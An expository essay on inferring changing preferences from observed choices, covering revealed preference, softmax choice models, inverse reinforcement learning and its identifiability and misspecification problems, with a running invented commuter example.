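# Inferring Changing Preferences from Behaviour, for Single Agents and for Agents That Interact

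## How preferences are read from behaviour

In preference inference, an observer, which may be a person or a system, works out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a shopper, a driver, an animal or a computer program. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s. Psychologists study how people infer each other's preferences, and since about 2000 machine-learning researchers have written algorithms for the task under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Most of this work assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same. But preferences change, and an observer who sees only behaviour has to decide whether a change in behaviour comes from a change in preferences.

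Ana, an invented commuter, either cycles to work or takes the bus. She cycles on 60% of working days in spring and 90% in autumn. Several explanations could account for this increase. The most obvious is that she has come to like cycling more, but she may like it exactly as much as before and act on that preference more consistently. She may have learned that the bus is slower than she thought, or she may have spent the spring finding out whether she liked cycling at all. Or a colleague may have started cycling the same road, and Ana may be cycling for the company.

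### Choices as evidence

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from a person's choices rather than from what she says. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. If Ana could have had either of two things and took one, she presumably likes it at least as much as the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says this approach is attractive because an observer can infer a person's preferences directly from her choices and also express how strong they are as a single number, a utility.

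Choices can contradict each other, however, and then no utility function fits them. Suppose Ana spends €10 on fruit in each of two weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Ana buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | €10 | €8 |
| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | €10 | €8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had €2 left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must strictly prefer the week 1 basket. In week 2 the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. Sydney Afriat turned this into a general test in 1967. The observer links each basket to the ones the buyer could have afforded instead, then looks for a chain of links that returns to its starting point and includes at least one rejected basket that was strictly cheaper than the chosen one. Afriat proved that if no such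 chain exists, a utility function that increases with the quantity of each good can explain all the purchases.

Some records pass the test whatever the buyer chooses. If Ana's income doubles while prices stay the same, and she spends all of it both times, nothing she buys can make her fail. A failure is also ambiguous. Ana may have been confused, or she may have preferred pears in week 1 and apples in week 2 and chosen well both times. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes one utility function for the whole record.

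It also doesn't help with the commute. Ana faces the same two options every morning and sometimes takes one, sometimes the other. On a strict reading, she is indifferent between them in both spring and autumn, so the rise from 60% to 90% would carry no information. To use frequencies, the observer needs a model in which choice is partly random.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, built such a model to explain how ordinary people read one another. It starts from a rule giving the probability of each choice $c$ for any set of utilities $u$, then runs the rule backwards with Bayes's theorem:

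$$p(u \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid u)\,p(u)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(u)$ is what the observer believed about the utilities beforehand, and $p(c)$ is how probable the choice was on average over all the tastes the person might have had. Dividing by $p(c)$ makes a choice weaker evidence when most people would have made it. Taking one sweet of kind X when four other kinds were on offer, one of each, is strong evidence of liking X. Taking a bag of four sweets that happens to include X, when the alternative was a single sweet, is almost no evidence, because nearly anybody would have done the same. Jern and his co-authors had participants rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X, and the model's predictions agreed with the participants' inferences. This is evidence about how people infer preferences, but it doesn't show whether they infer them correctly, since the choosers were hypothetical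 and had no real tastes. By the same logic, Ana's ride to work during a bus strike should hardly change the observer's beliefs about her preferences.

### Watching instead of asking

Asking Ana would be much easier than watching her for two seasons. The usual reason to distrust her answer is that people describe themselves generously. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) summarises a long line of work in economics and marketing, according to which stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what sounds respectable, while choices reflect real constraints and trade-offs. Some agents, such as animals, cannot answer at all, and some wants are hard to put into a usable form even for a willing speaker. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning methods, repeats an example from robotics,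 where nobody knows quite what formula to write down so that a robot will scramble an egg properly.

Relying on behaviour without testimony makes preferences harder to convey and leaves out the reasons for them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) points out that it is far easier for someone to say she would like coffee at 8 every morning than to make it herself at 8 for several days so that a machine can infer this. Ana could say that she rides for the company, but a count of her rides doesn't show why she rides.

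Recent work on language models illustrates how hard it is to measure the gap between stated preferences and actual choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked each model to weigh the values against each other in the abstract, two at a time. For the revealed ranking, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which each course of action favours some values over others. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

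When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely from model to model. The experimenters then allowed "equal" or "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed the same answers to the dilemmas too, it fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained to rank. So the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the experimenter forces a choice. The term "revealed" is also loose here, since the models only answered questions about described situations and did not act in them. The result is a problem for revealed preference generally, because people often have to choose even when they are indifferent. Ana has to get to work somehow, so her record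 can't show that either option would do.

### The commute as a decision process

Today's choice can also affect tomorrow's options. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its *states* describe the situation at each step, such as the weather and whether Ana's legs are stiff or loose. Its *actions* are what the agent can do, which for Ana means cycling or taking the bus. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each state tomorrow, given today's state and action. The *reward function* gives the immediate utility of taking an action in a state, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward is worth if it comes a day later. A *policy* is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. Ana's 60% and 90% summarise her policy in two seasons.

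The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ adds up everything that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state $s'$.

In a made-up example that ignores the weather, a ride always leaves Ana's legs loose the next morning, while a bus day leaves them stiff. Cycling gives her a reward of 4 with loose legs but only 1 with stiff ones. The bus gives 2 either way, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If she keeps cycling on loose legs, the discounted rewards add up to 40. On a stiff morning, cycling is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37, while taking the bus and cycling from the next day on is worth 2 + 0.9 × 37 = 35.3. So she cycles, although she would enjoy the bus more that day. An observer who took each ride as a sign of that day's enjoyment would wrongly infer that she enjoyed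 cycling more. Her choices depend on action values, which depend on more than rewards. With the same rewards and a discount factor below one third, she would take the bus on every stiff morning.

The real figures also differ from the model's because Ana sometimes chooses different actions in the same state, while the best policy in an MDP like this one almost always picks a single action in each state. According to Rawat and Rust, economists deal with this by assuming that the agent sees more of the state than the observer does. Ana knows whether she slept badly or has a heavy bag, so her deliberate choices look random to someone who knows neither.

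### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from a record of what the agent did. The observer also knows the states, the actions, and usually the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in this form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching machines skills from demonstrations and for finding out what natural systems are optimising.

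Ng and Russell also met the first difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning. If the reward is zero for every action in every state, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can therefore rule out an agent who does not care about anything. Complete indifference would fit Ana's rides in spring and autumn, and any other record she might have left. Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic. Among all the reward functions that make the observed policy optimal, their algorithms choose one under which that policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The preference for a wide margin is the designers' choice, and Ana's rides are no evidence for it.

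How serious this difficulty is depends on what the observer assumes about how agents choose. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats an IRL problem as incomplete without a model of behaviour, meaning the relation between reward and policy that the algorithm has to invert. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, zero reward fits any behaviour. If the observer assumes the softmax rule, under which an agent takes better options more often but not always, zero reward implies that Ana cycles on half of all days, which matches neither 60% nor 90%. This rules out zero reward but leaves many other explanations. The reward functions that fit the behaviour under a given model form the feasible reward set, which nearly always has more than one member.

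### Does it work?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can predict behaviour at very large scale. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied it to route choice, in what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published use. Each stretch of road is a state and each permitted turn is an action. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and travelling earns a negative reward until the traveller arrives. The largest reward function had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments to individual stretches of road, and was trained on 110 million trips.

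They report a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, measured by how often the model's best route exactly matches the traveller's real one. The baseline is the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. These gains are relative. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a little under seven percentage points. The 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, and only in a test set of nine metropolitan areas. Overlap between predicted and real routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for driving worldwide. The gains over the next-best IRL method were 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, so most of the improvement came from learning detailed rewards from trips and little from the new algorithm, whose clearer advantage was faster training.

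A model can get better at matching travellers' routes without learning what they want. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate never closes and drivers used the road anyway. The model accounted for them by giving that stretch a large bonus in its reward function. This improved its predictions, but the bonus made up for the map error rather than representing a preference for the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect travellers' real preferences. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some of them probably record routes Google had suggested.

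The study makes three assumptions that are common in IRL. First, it assumes a known choice rule. In the best-performing version, travellers choose noisily over the next ten steps and follow the best route after that. Second, it fits a fixed reward to two weeks of trips, which assumes that tastes did not change during that time. Third, it models a single agent and represents other travellers only through predicted travel times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a similar complaint about aligning AI with human rewards, which they say assumes preferences that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". The three assumptions may do little harm over two weeks of driving, but Ana's two figures are half a year apart, and any of the three could have failed in between.

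## Turning choice frequencies into utilities

To get from Ana's 60% and 90% to utilities, the observer has to assume a rule that links the two. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, also called the logit model or Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the utility of option $a$, the sum runs over every option on the menu, and $\beta$ is the consistency parameter. At $\beta = 0$ Ana picks at random. When $\beta$ is large, she picks the better option almost every time. The two standard derivations of this rule differ over where the randomness comes from.

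### Two derivations

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. This assumption is now called Luce's choice axiom. If Ana rides three times for every two bus trips when those are her only options, the ratio stays three to two when she can also walk. The observer can give any one option $z$ a strength of 1 and define the strength $v(a)$ of every other option as the odds of choosing it over $z$. By the axiom these odds hold on every menu, so the probability of choosing an option is its share of the menu's total strength, $v(a)/\sum_b v(b)$. Any positive number is the exponential of something, so the observer can write $v(a)$ as $e^{\beta u(a)}$, which gives the softmax rule. The exponential is only notation at this point, although some theories take it as the definition of utility. The strengths of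 Ana's options are fixed, and each morning she in effect draws from a lottery weighted by them. The axiom doesn't explain why her choices vary.

The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula in the 1970s with an agent who always takes the best option. On a given morning, option $a$ is worth $u(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a shock that only Ana can see, like her heavy bag. The shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, in which a shock falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose option $a$ is worth $x$ in total today. Each rival $b$ is worth less than that with probability $\exp(-e^{u(b)-x})$. Multiplying these probabilities by the density of $a$'s total at $x$, and integrating over all $x$, gives

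$$P(a)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u(a)-x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_b e^{u(b)}\Big)\,dx=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)}}$$

Multiplying the shocks by $\sigma$ gives the softmax rule with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. The distribution is chosen mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive, but with normally distributed shocks the observer would have to compute integrals that have no closed form.

So for McFadden, "noise" is the observer's ignorance, and Ana never makes a mistake. Some machine-learning methods treat it as the agent's error instead. Others assume that the agent values randomness for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust find hard to motivate because it is unclear why anybody would care how random their policy is. They also mention an account by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which finding out about the options takes effort and the agent stops before she is sure. All of these accounts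 give the same frequencies in a one-off choice. But a rise in $\beta$ between spring and autumn could mean that Ana's mornings have become more regular, that she makes fewer mistakes, or that she knows her options better.

### A change of taste or steadier choosing

With two options, the softmax rule reduces to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cycle})}{P(\text{bus})} = \beta\,\big[u(\text{cycle}) - u(\text{bus})\big]$$

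The left-hand side, the log-odds, is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in spring and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in autumn. If $\beta$ is 1 in both seasons, the utility gap between cycling and the bus has grown more than fivefold. If the gap has stayed at 0.41, $\beta$ has risen from 1 to about 5.4. If the gap has doubled, $\beta$ has risen to about 2.7. All three accounts reproduce both figures exactly, so watching Ana make the same choice on a thousand more mornings would not tell us which is right.

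Observing more mornings would at least make the log-odds estimates more precise. These estimates become more sensitive to a few choices as the probability of cycling approaches 0 or 1. Suppose each season has 60 working days. Three fewer or three more rides would change the spring estimate to 0.20 or 0.62, and the autumn estimate to 1.73 or 2.94. If Ana had cycled every day in a season, the estimate for that season would be infinite.

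The scale problem is general. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that behaviour does not identify the scale of the reward separately from the temperature, which is $1/\beta$. They follow the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring all utilities in those units. This is harmless within one season, but doing it in both seasons assumes that Ana's consistency did not change, and whether it changed is half of what the observer wanted to find out.

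Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that an observer who assumes softmax can have $\beta$ wrong by any amount and still infer the reward without error. But they count two reward functions as the same if they rank all policies in the same order, and multiplying every reward by 5.4 doesn't change the order. By that measure Ana's preference never changed, since she preferred cycling in both seasons. That is enough for a machine that only has to pick her favourite, but not for someone asking whether she likes cycling more than she used to.

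*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same equivalence to treat an agent with an unexpected $\beta$ as one with a rescaled reward. Its bound on the value such an agent appears to lose grows with the square of the relative error in $\beta$. This squared factor is 0.01 if $\beta$ is 10% off and 16 if it is off fivefold.

Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, which *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among its own limitations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values in small grid worlds and found that setting $\beta$ slightly too low did less harm than setting it slightly too high. With few demonstrations, the low value even worked better than the true one. A plausible reason is that a high $\beta$ assumes consistent choices, so every odd move counts as strong evidence of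 an odd preference.

If the bus fare varies, an observer can distinguish the two explanations of Ana's behaviour by measuring how she responds to it. Suppose that in spring each euro off the fare lowers her log-odds of cycling by 0.2, which makes her preference for cycling worth about €2. If a euro still changes the log-odds by 0.2 in autumn, the preference is now worth €11 and her taste has changed. If a euro now changes them by 1.08, the preference is still worth about €2 and she is choosing more consistently. Choices between the bus and walking would also help, because more consistent choosing should make those more lopsided too, while a new taste for cycling should not affect them.

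Both tests require either the value of a euro to Ana or her view of walking to stay fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that this kind of requirement is hard to avoid. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), their result means that an observer generally cannot infer a reward function and a choice rule at the same time, and has to assume the rule or learn it from other data. Skalse and Abate add that preferring the simplest combined explanation doesn't solve the problem.

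### From single choices to sequences

When today's choice affects tomorrow's options, action values $Q(s,a)$ take the place of utilities in the softmax rule. The value of a future state also changes, because Ana will again choose the best option after seeing that morning's shocks. With Gumbel shocks, her expected value is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to run this model backwards, in a step now called the Hotz-Miller inversion:

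$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big]$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting, without solving the agent's planning problem. But it yields only differences between action values, and getting from those to rewards takes a further assumption.

Suppose again that Ana's legs are loose after a ride and stiff after a bus day, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, and that she cycles on 70% of loose mornings and 50% of stiff ones. The log-odds of cycling are 0.85 and 0. The observer assumes that the bus has a reward of 0 in either state, which makes it an *anchor action*, one whose reward the observer claims to know. A bus trip then has the same action value on both kinds of morning, since it gives the same reward and leads to the same stiff legs. She takes the bus on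 50% of stiff mornings and 30% of loose ones, so a loose morning must be worth log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 more than a stiff one. Discounted by a day, this difference is 0.46, and it adds to the action value of every ride because a ride leads to loose legs. Subtracting it from the log-odds leaves a reward for cycling of 0.39 on loose mornings and −0.46 on stiff ones. On this reading, Ana dislikes cycling on stiff mornings and does it half the time for the sake of the next day, even though her even split looks like indifference.

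If the anchor is wrong, the utility we infer from it will be wrong too. For example, sitting on the bus might be a relief when her legs are stiff, and so have a utility of 1.

| Assumption about the bus | Cycling, loose legs | Cycling, stiff legs | Bus, loose legs | Bus, stiff legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 on every morning | 0.39 | −0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth 1 on stiff mornings | 1.29 | 1.44 | 0 | 1 |

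Both rows produce exactly 70% and 50%. In the second row, Ana enjoys cycling on stiff legs more than taking the bus. Two observed frequencies cannot determine four rewards, so the observer has to assume values for the other two. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous".

Machine-learning researchers derived the same model in a different way. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) described behaviour by its features, which for Ana might be minutes in the rain or metres climbed. Their method, maximum causal entropy IRL, finds the most random policy whose discounted feature totals match the observed ones. The solution is the softmax rule with the value formula above, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Rawat and Rust show that an economist who fits the same reward by maximum likelihood gets the same result, because the likelihood peaks where the model's feature totals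 equal Ana's. They call the two models nearly isomorphic.

The earlier Bayesian version of IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead applies softmax to action values computed as if the agent will choose perfectly from tomorrow on. Here the inferred utilities do depend on whether the noise represents shocks or mistakes, because an agent who expects more shocks tomorrow values tomorrow differently from one who expects to stop making mistakes.

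The observer can draw some conclusions without an anchor. If we choose any number $c(s)$ for each state and add $c(s)$ minus the discounted expected value of $c$ in the next state to every reward, Ana's behaviour stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues note that every reward function consistent with her behaviour differs from her true one by a change of this form. The change also shifts the value of all policies equally, so the *difference* in value between two policies stays the same. In the table, always cycling is worth 3.9 more than always taking the bus if Ana starts with loose legs, whichever row is true. The observer can compute this difference by using the logarithm of her choice probabilities in place of the reward. The same method shows how much Ana would gain or lose if some options disappeared and she adapted.

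This works only while the discount factor and the transitions stay the same. If a new stretching routine kept Ana's legs loose whatever she did, the advantage of always cycling would be 3.9 in the first row and 12.9 in the second. Van der Laan and colleagues say that such predictions need further restrictions on the reward. Watching Ana before and after the new routine would help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions identify the reward up to a constant. Every figure is still in units of noise, so comparing spring with autumn raises the problem of $\beta$ again.

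### Duplicate options and risk

Luce's axiom fails in a well-known case, the red bus and the blue bus. In spring Ana cycles on 60% of days and takes a red bus on 40%. The company then adds a blue bus with the same route and timetable, and Ana doesn't care about colour. Presumably she still cycles on 60% of days and splits the rest between the two buses. But the axiom keeps the odds of cycling against the red bus at three to two, and the blue bus is as attractive as the red one. The predicted shares are therefore 3/7 for cycling and 2/7 for each bus, so cycling falls to about 43%.

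The problem arises because McFadden's derivation gives each bus its own independent shock. A second bus therefore gives Ana a second chance of a good shock, which adds log 2 = 0.69 in the value formula. That is more than her whole preference for cycling in spring. But whatever puts her off one bus also puts her off the other. Economists handle this by letting the shocks of similar options be correlated, as in the nested logit model, where Ana first chooses between cycling and the bus and then picks a bus colour. This correction works only if the observer already knows which options are similar.

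Softmax can also mislead an observer who infers utilities from choices. Suppose Ana's actual shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The log-odds of cycling against the red bus have risen from 0.41 to 1.10, so an observer who applies softmax to the three options would conclude that her preference for cycling over the red bus had almost tripled, even though only the menu has changed.

Softmax alone also cannot represent attitudes to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already won €1,000 and to play safe if they have won nothing. The state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot describe this behaviour. Standard IRL models also assume that the agent cares only about the average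 total reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead apply a utility function to the total reward. This function flattens as the total grows if the agent avoids risk, and steepens if the agent seeks it. Even when the observer knows the rewards, behaviour in one environment fits a set of such functions, some of which give wrong predictions in other environments. Demonstrations from several environments narrow the set.

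Ana's bus takes either 20 or 50 minutes, equally often, while cycling always takes 35. Suppose she cycles because she hates not knowing when she will arrive. An observer who compares only average times will infer that she likes cycling. When the bus becomes punctual and she goes back to it, he will infer that her taste has changed.

### What a wrong choice rule costs

People don't follow softmax exactly, which can make the inferred reward wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard rules before inference fails. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes their condition for softmax as fairly lenient: with unlimited data, the observer still learns which policies are best if the agent takes the best actions most often. The condition would fail if habit kept Ana on the bus on most days when cycling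 was better for her.

Their 2024 paper measures how large the error can be, and its results are much less reassuring. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their own formula the angle between them is 60 degrees, so the rewards still partly agree.

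The reason is the same freedom that made an anchor necessary. A term built from $c(s)$ that has no effect on behaviour at a discount factor of 0.90 leaves a remainder at 0.91, equal to one hundredth of $c$ at the next state. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward.

They also prove that no continuous choice rule, including softmax, is safe against small errors in the observed policy. The simplest case is an agent who is nearly indifferent. Ana's behaviour would be almost identical whether she cycled on 51% of days or 49%, but the two rates imply opposite preferences.

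These are worst cases, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) had already argued that worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The paper constructs one itself. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but leads the observer to an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance. But the construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the actions in the data, which real biases don't do. In the paper's example, it makes a tiny interval around the one observed action a billion times more likely under certain rewards.

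Hong and colleagues then prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most $2/c$ times the average gap between the true and assumed policies. The constant $c$ now measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward. The condition roughly means that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise must not make it more attractive. They give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

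Their experiments fit the optimistic view. In three grid worlds, they simulated agents that were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and small departures from the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, first with simulated biases and then with a policy trained to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The error shrank as the observer's model moved towards the human policy. It had to reach zero once the two matched, so the informative result is that it did not grow sharply before then.

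The two sides mostly describe different problems. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank every policy in opposite order. In the experiments, the observer had to find only one number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the large invisible terms that produced the 0.5 result could not arise.

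The example of Ana's legs shows the same contrast. With the bus fixed at 0, an observer who uses a discount factor of 0.8 when the true one is 0.9 gets 0.44 and −0.41 for cycling instead of the correct 0.39 and −0.46. So small errors seem harmless when the observer already knows most of the reward's form. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward might avoid their result if the true reward satisfies the restriction, but the observer cannot check that from behaviour.

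Large errors in the observer's model, however, can seriously distort the inferred utilities. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared an observer who knew an agent's bias with one who always assumed softmax with $\beta = 10$. Assuming the wrong model made the inferences far worse than the biases themselves did when the observer knew about them. One of the agents looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further off. The softmax observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. Likewise, if Ana never thinks past today, her even split on stiff mornings means that she is indifferent, and the observer infers a dislike of −0.46 only because it wrongly assumes she plans ahead.

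## Treating utility as the logarithm of a probability

The softmax rule ties utilities to the logarithms of choice probabilities, but only by assuming that people choose in a particular way. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun made the stronger claim that a single probability model of everything that happens to an agent, including its actions and observations, can describe both its behaviour and what it wants. An observer could then attribute preferences even to a system with no reward signal, because some histories are more probable for it than others.

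### Why a logarithm

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, start from the utility gain $u(A \mid B)$, which is how much better things get if $A$ happens when $B$ is already the case. They require gains to be real numbers. They also require gains to add up, so that coffee and a croissant together bring the gain from the coffee plus the gain from the croissant once you have the coffee. Finally, a more probable event must bring a larger gain. Their theorem is that only one kind of function meets these conditions:

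$$u(A \mid B) = \alpha \log P(A \mid B), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The proof starts from the last condition, which gives equally probable events the same gain. The gain is therefore some increasing function $f$ of probability. If $n$ events follow one another, each with probability $p$ given the earlier ones, all of them happen with probability $p^n$. Since gains add up, $f(p^n) = n f(p)$. An event that is certain to happen therefore has a gain of 0, and because $f$ is increasing, any less probable event has a negative gain.

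If a ride has probability 0.9 on an autumn day and 0.6 on a spring day, and days are independent, then four autumn rides in a row have a probability of 0.66 and five have 0.59. One spring ride falls between them, so $f(0.6)$ must lie between $4f(0.9)$ and $5f(0.9)$. Ten spring rides in a row fall between 48 and 49 autumn rides, so the ratio of $f(0.6)$ to $f(0.9)$ is between 4.8 and 4.9. Longer runs bring the bounds closer to log 0.6 divided by log 0.9, which is about 4.85. The same argument works for any two probabilities, so $f$ must be a multiple of the logarithm.

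### Are the conditions reasonable?

The first condition is restrictive because the theorem needs the same $f$ for every event. If Ana cycles on 90% of autumn days and drinks tea on 90% of mornings, the ride and the tea must bring her the same gain. This amounts to assuming that one consistency parameter applies to everything she does.

Additivity by itself rules out very little. It doesn't require a second coffee to be worth as much as the first, because the gain from the second is conditional on having had the first. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun define the gain from $A$ given $B$ as the utility of $A$ and $B$ together minus the utility of $B$. Differences of this kind add up whatever the utilities are.

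Most of the argument depends on the condition that more probable events are more desirable. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, call this a "teleological" reading of probability, in which $A$ is more probable than $B$ *because* it is more desirable. Suppose Ana's bus gets stuck in traffic on 80% of trips. A jam would then be worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more to her than a clear road. If the bus got stuck every time, the jam would have a gain of 0, the highest possible. The condition also makes "arrives safely or has an accident" more desirable than "arrives safely", since the first is more probable.

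An obvious defence is to apply the condition only to what Ana controls. The 2010 paper separates propensities, the probabilities with which a system produces its own outputs, from plausibilities, the probabilities it assigns to its inputs. Taking the bus is an output and the jam is an input. The condition is much more reasonable for outputs alone, but then the theorem adds little to the softmax account of Ana's choices. The 2009 paper instead treats the environment as a second system with its own preferred histories, so frequent jams could express the road's preferences. The mathematics allows this, but an observer interested in Ana would still need to know which events she caused.

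The observer also has to assume the sign of $\alpha$, because Ana's frequencies alone would fit either sign. The 2011 paper lets $\alpha$ be negative for an adversary, who makes the least desirable events the most probable.

### Default probabilities

Later versions of the theory measure choices against a default. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reuse the three conditions for the cost of changing one's behaviour, with rarer outcomes costing more to bring about. So a jam no longer has to be desirable because it is common. The probability of choosing $x$ becomes

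$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}$$

Here $p_0$ is what Ana would do without weighing her options, and $U(x)$ is what she gains from $x$. At $\beta = 0$ she follows the default, and as $\beta$ grows she settles on the best option. These probabilities maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{D(p \,\|\, p_0)}{\beta}$$

The first term is her expected gain. In the second, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$ over her choices. It measures how far she has moved from the default, and dividing it by $\beta$ turns it into a penalty.

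Suppose Ana has cycled for years, so that her default is to cycle with probability 0.9 and take the bus with probability 0.1. In spring she actually cycles on 60% of days. With $\beta = 1$,

$$U(\text{bus}) - U(\text{cycle}) = \log\frac{0.4}{0.1} - \log\frac{0.6}{0.9} = \log 6 = 1.79$$

She takes the bus less often than she cycles, but the bus's inferred utility is 1.79 higher. She doesn't take it every day because giving up the bike would carry a penalty of log 10 = 2.30, which is more than she would gain.

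The default also changes how we interpret the rise to 90% in autumn.

| Default share of cycling, spring | Default share of cycling, autumn | Preference for cycling, spring | Preference for cycling, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 90% | −1.79 | 0 |
| 50% | 86% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In the first two rows the default stays the same, so it cancels out of the comparison. Both rows show a shift of 1.79 towards cycling, although they differ in what she preferred in spring. In the third row her preference hasn't changed, but cycling became a habit over the summer.

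We cannot tell from her choices which row is true, because any change in the default can be offset by a change in $U$. We could try to estimate the default by watching her on mornings when she has no time to think, since in the formula her choices approach the default at low $\beta$. This works only if she wants the same things when she is in a hurry, and on those mornings she may want whichever option is faster.

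With equal default probabilities, the formula is the ordinary softmax rule. Unequal defaults can fix the problem of the red and blue buses. If the two buses split the default probability that one bus had before, adding the blue bus leaves the probability of cycling at 60%. As with the nested logit model, though, the observer has to know that the buses are duplicates.

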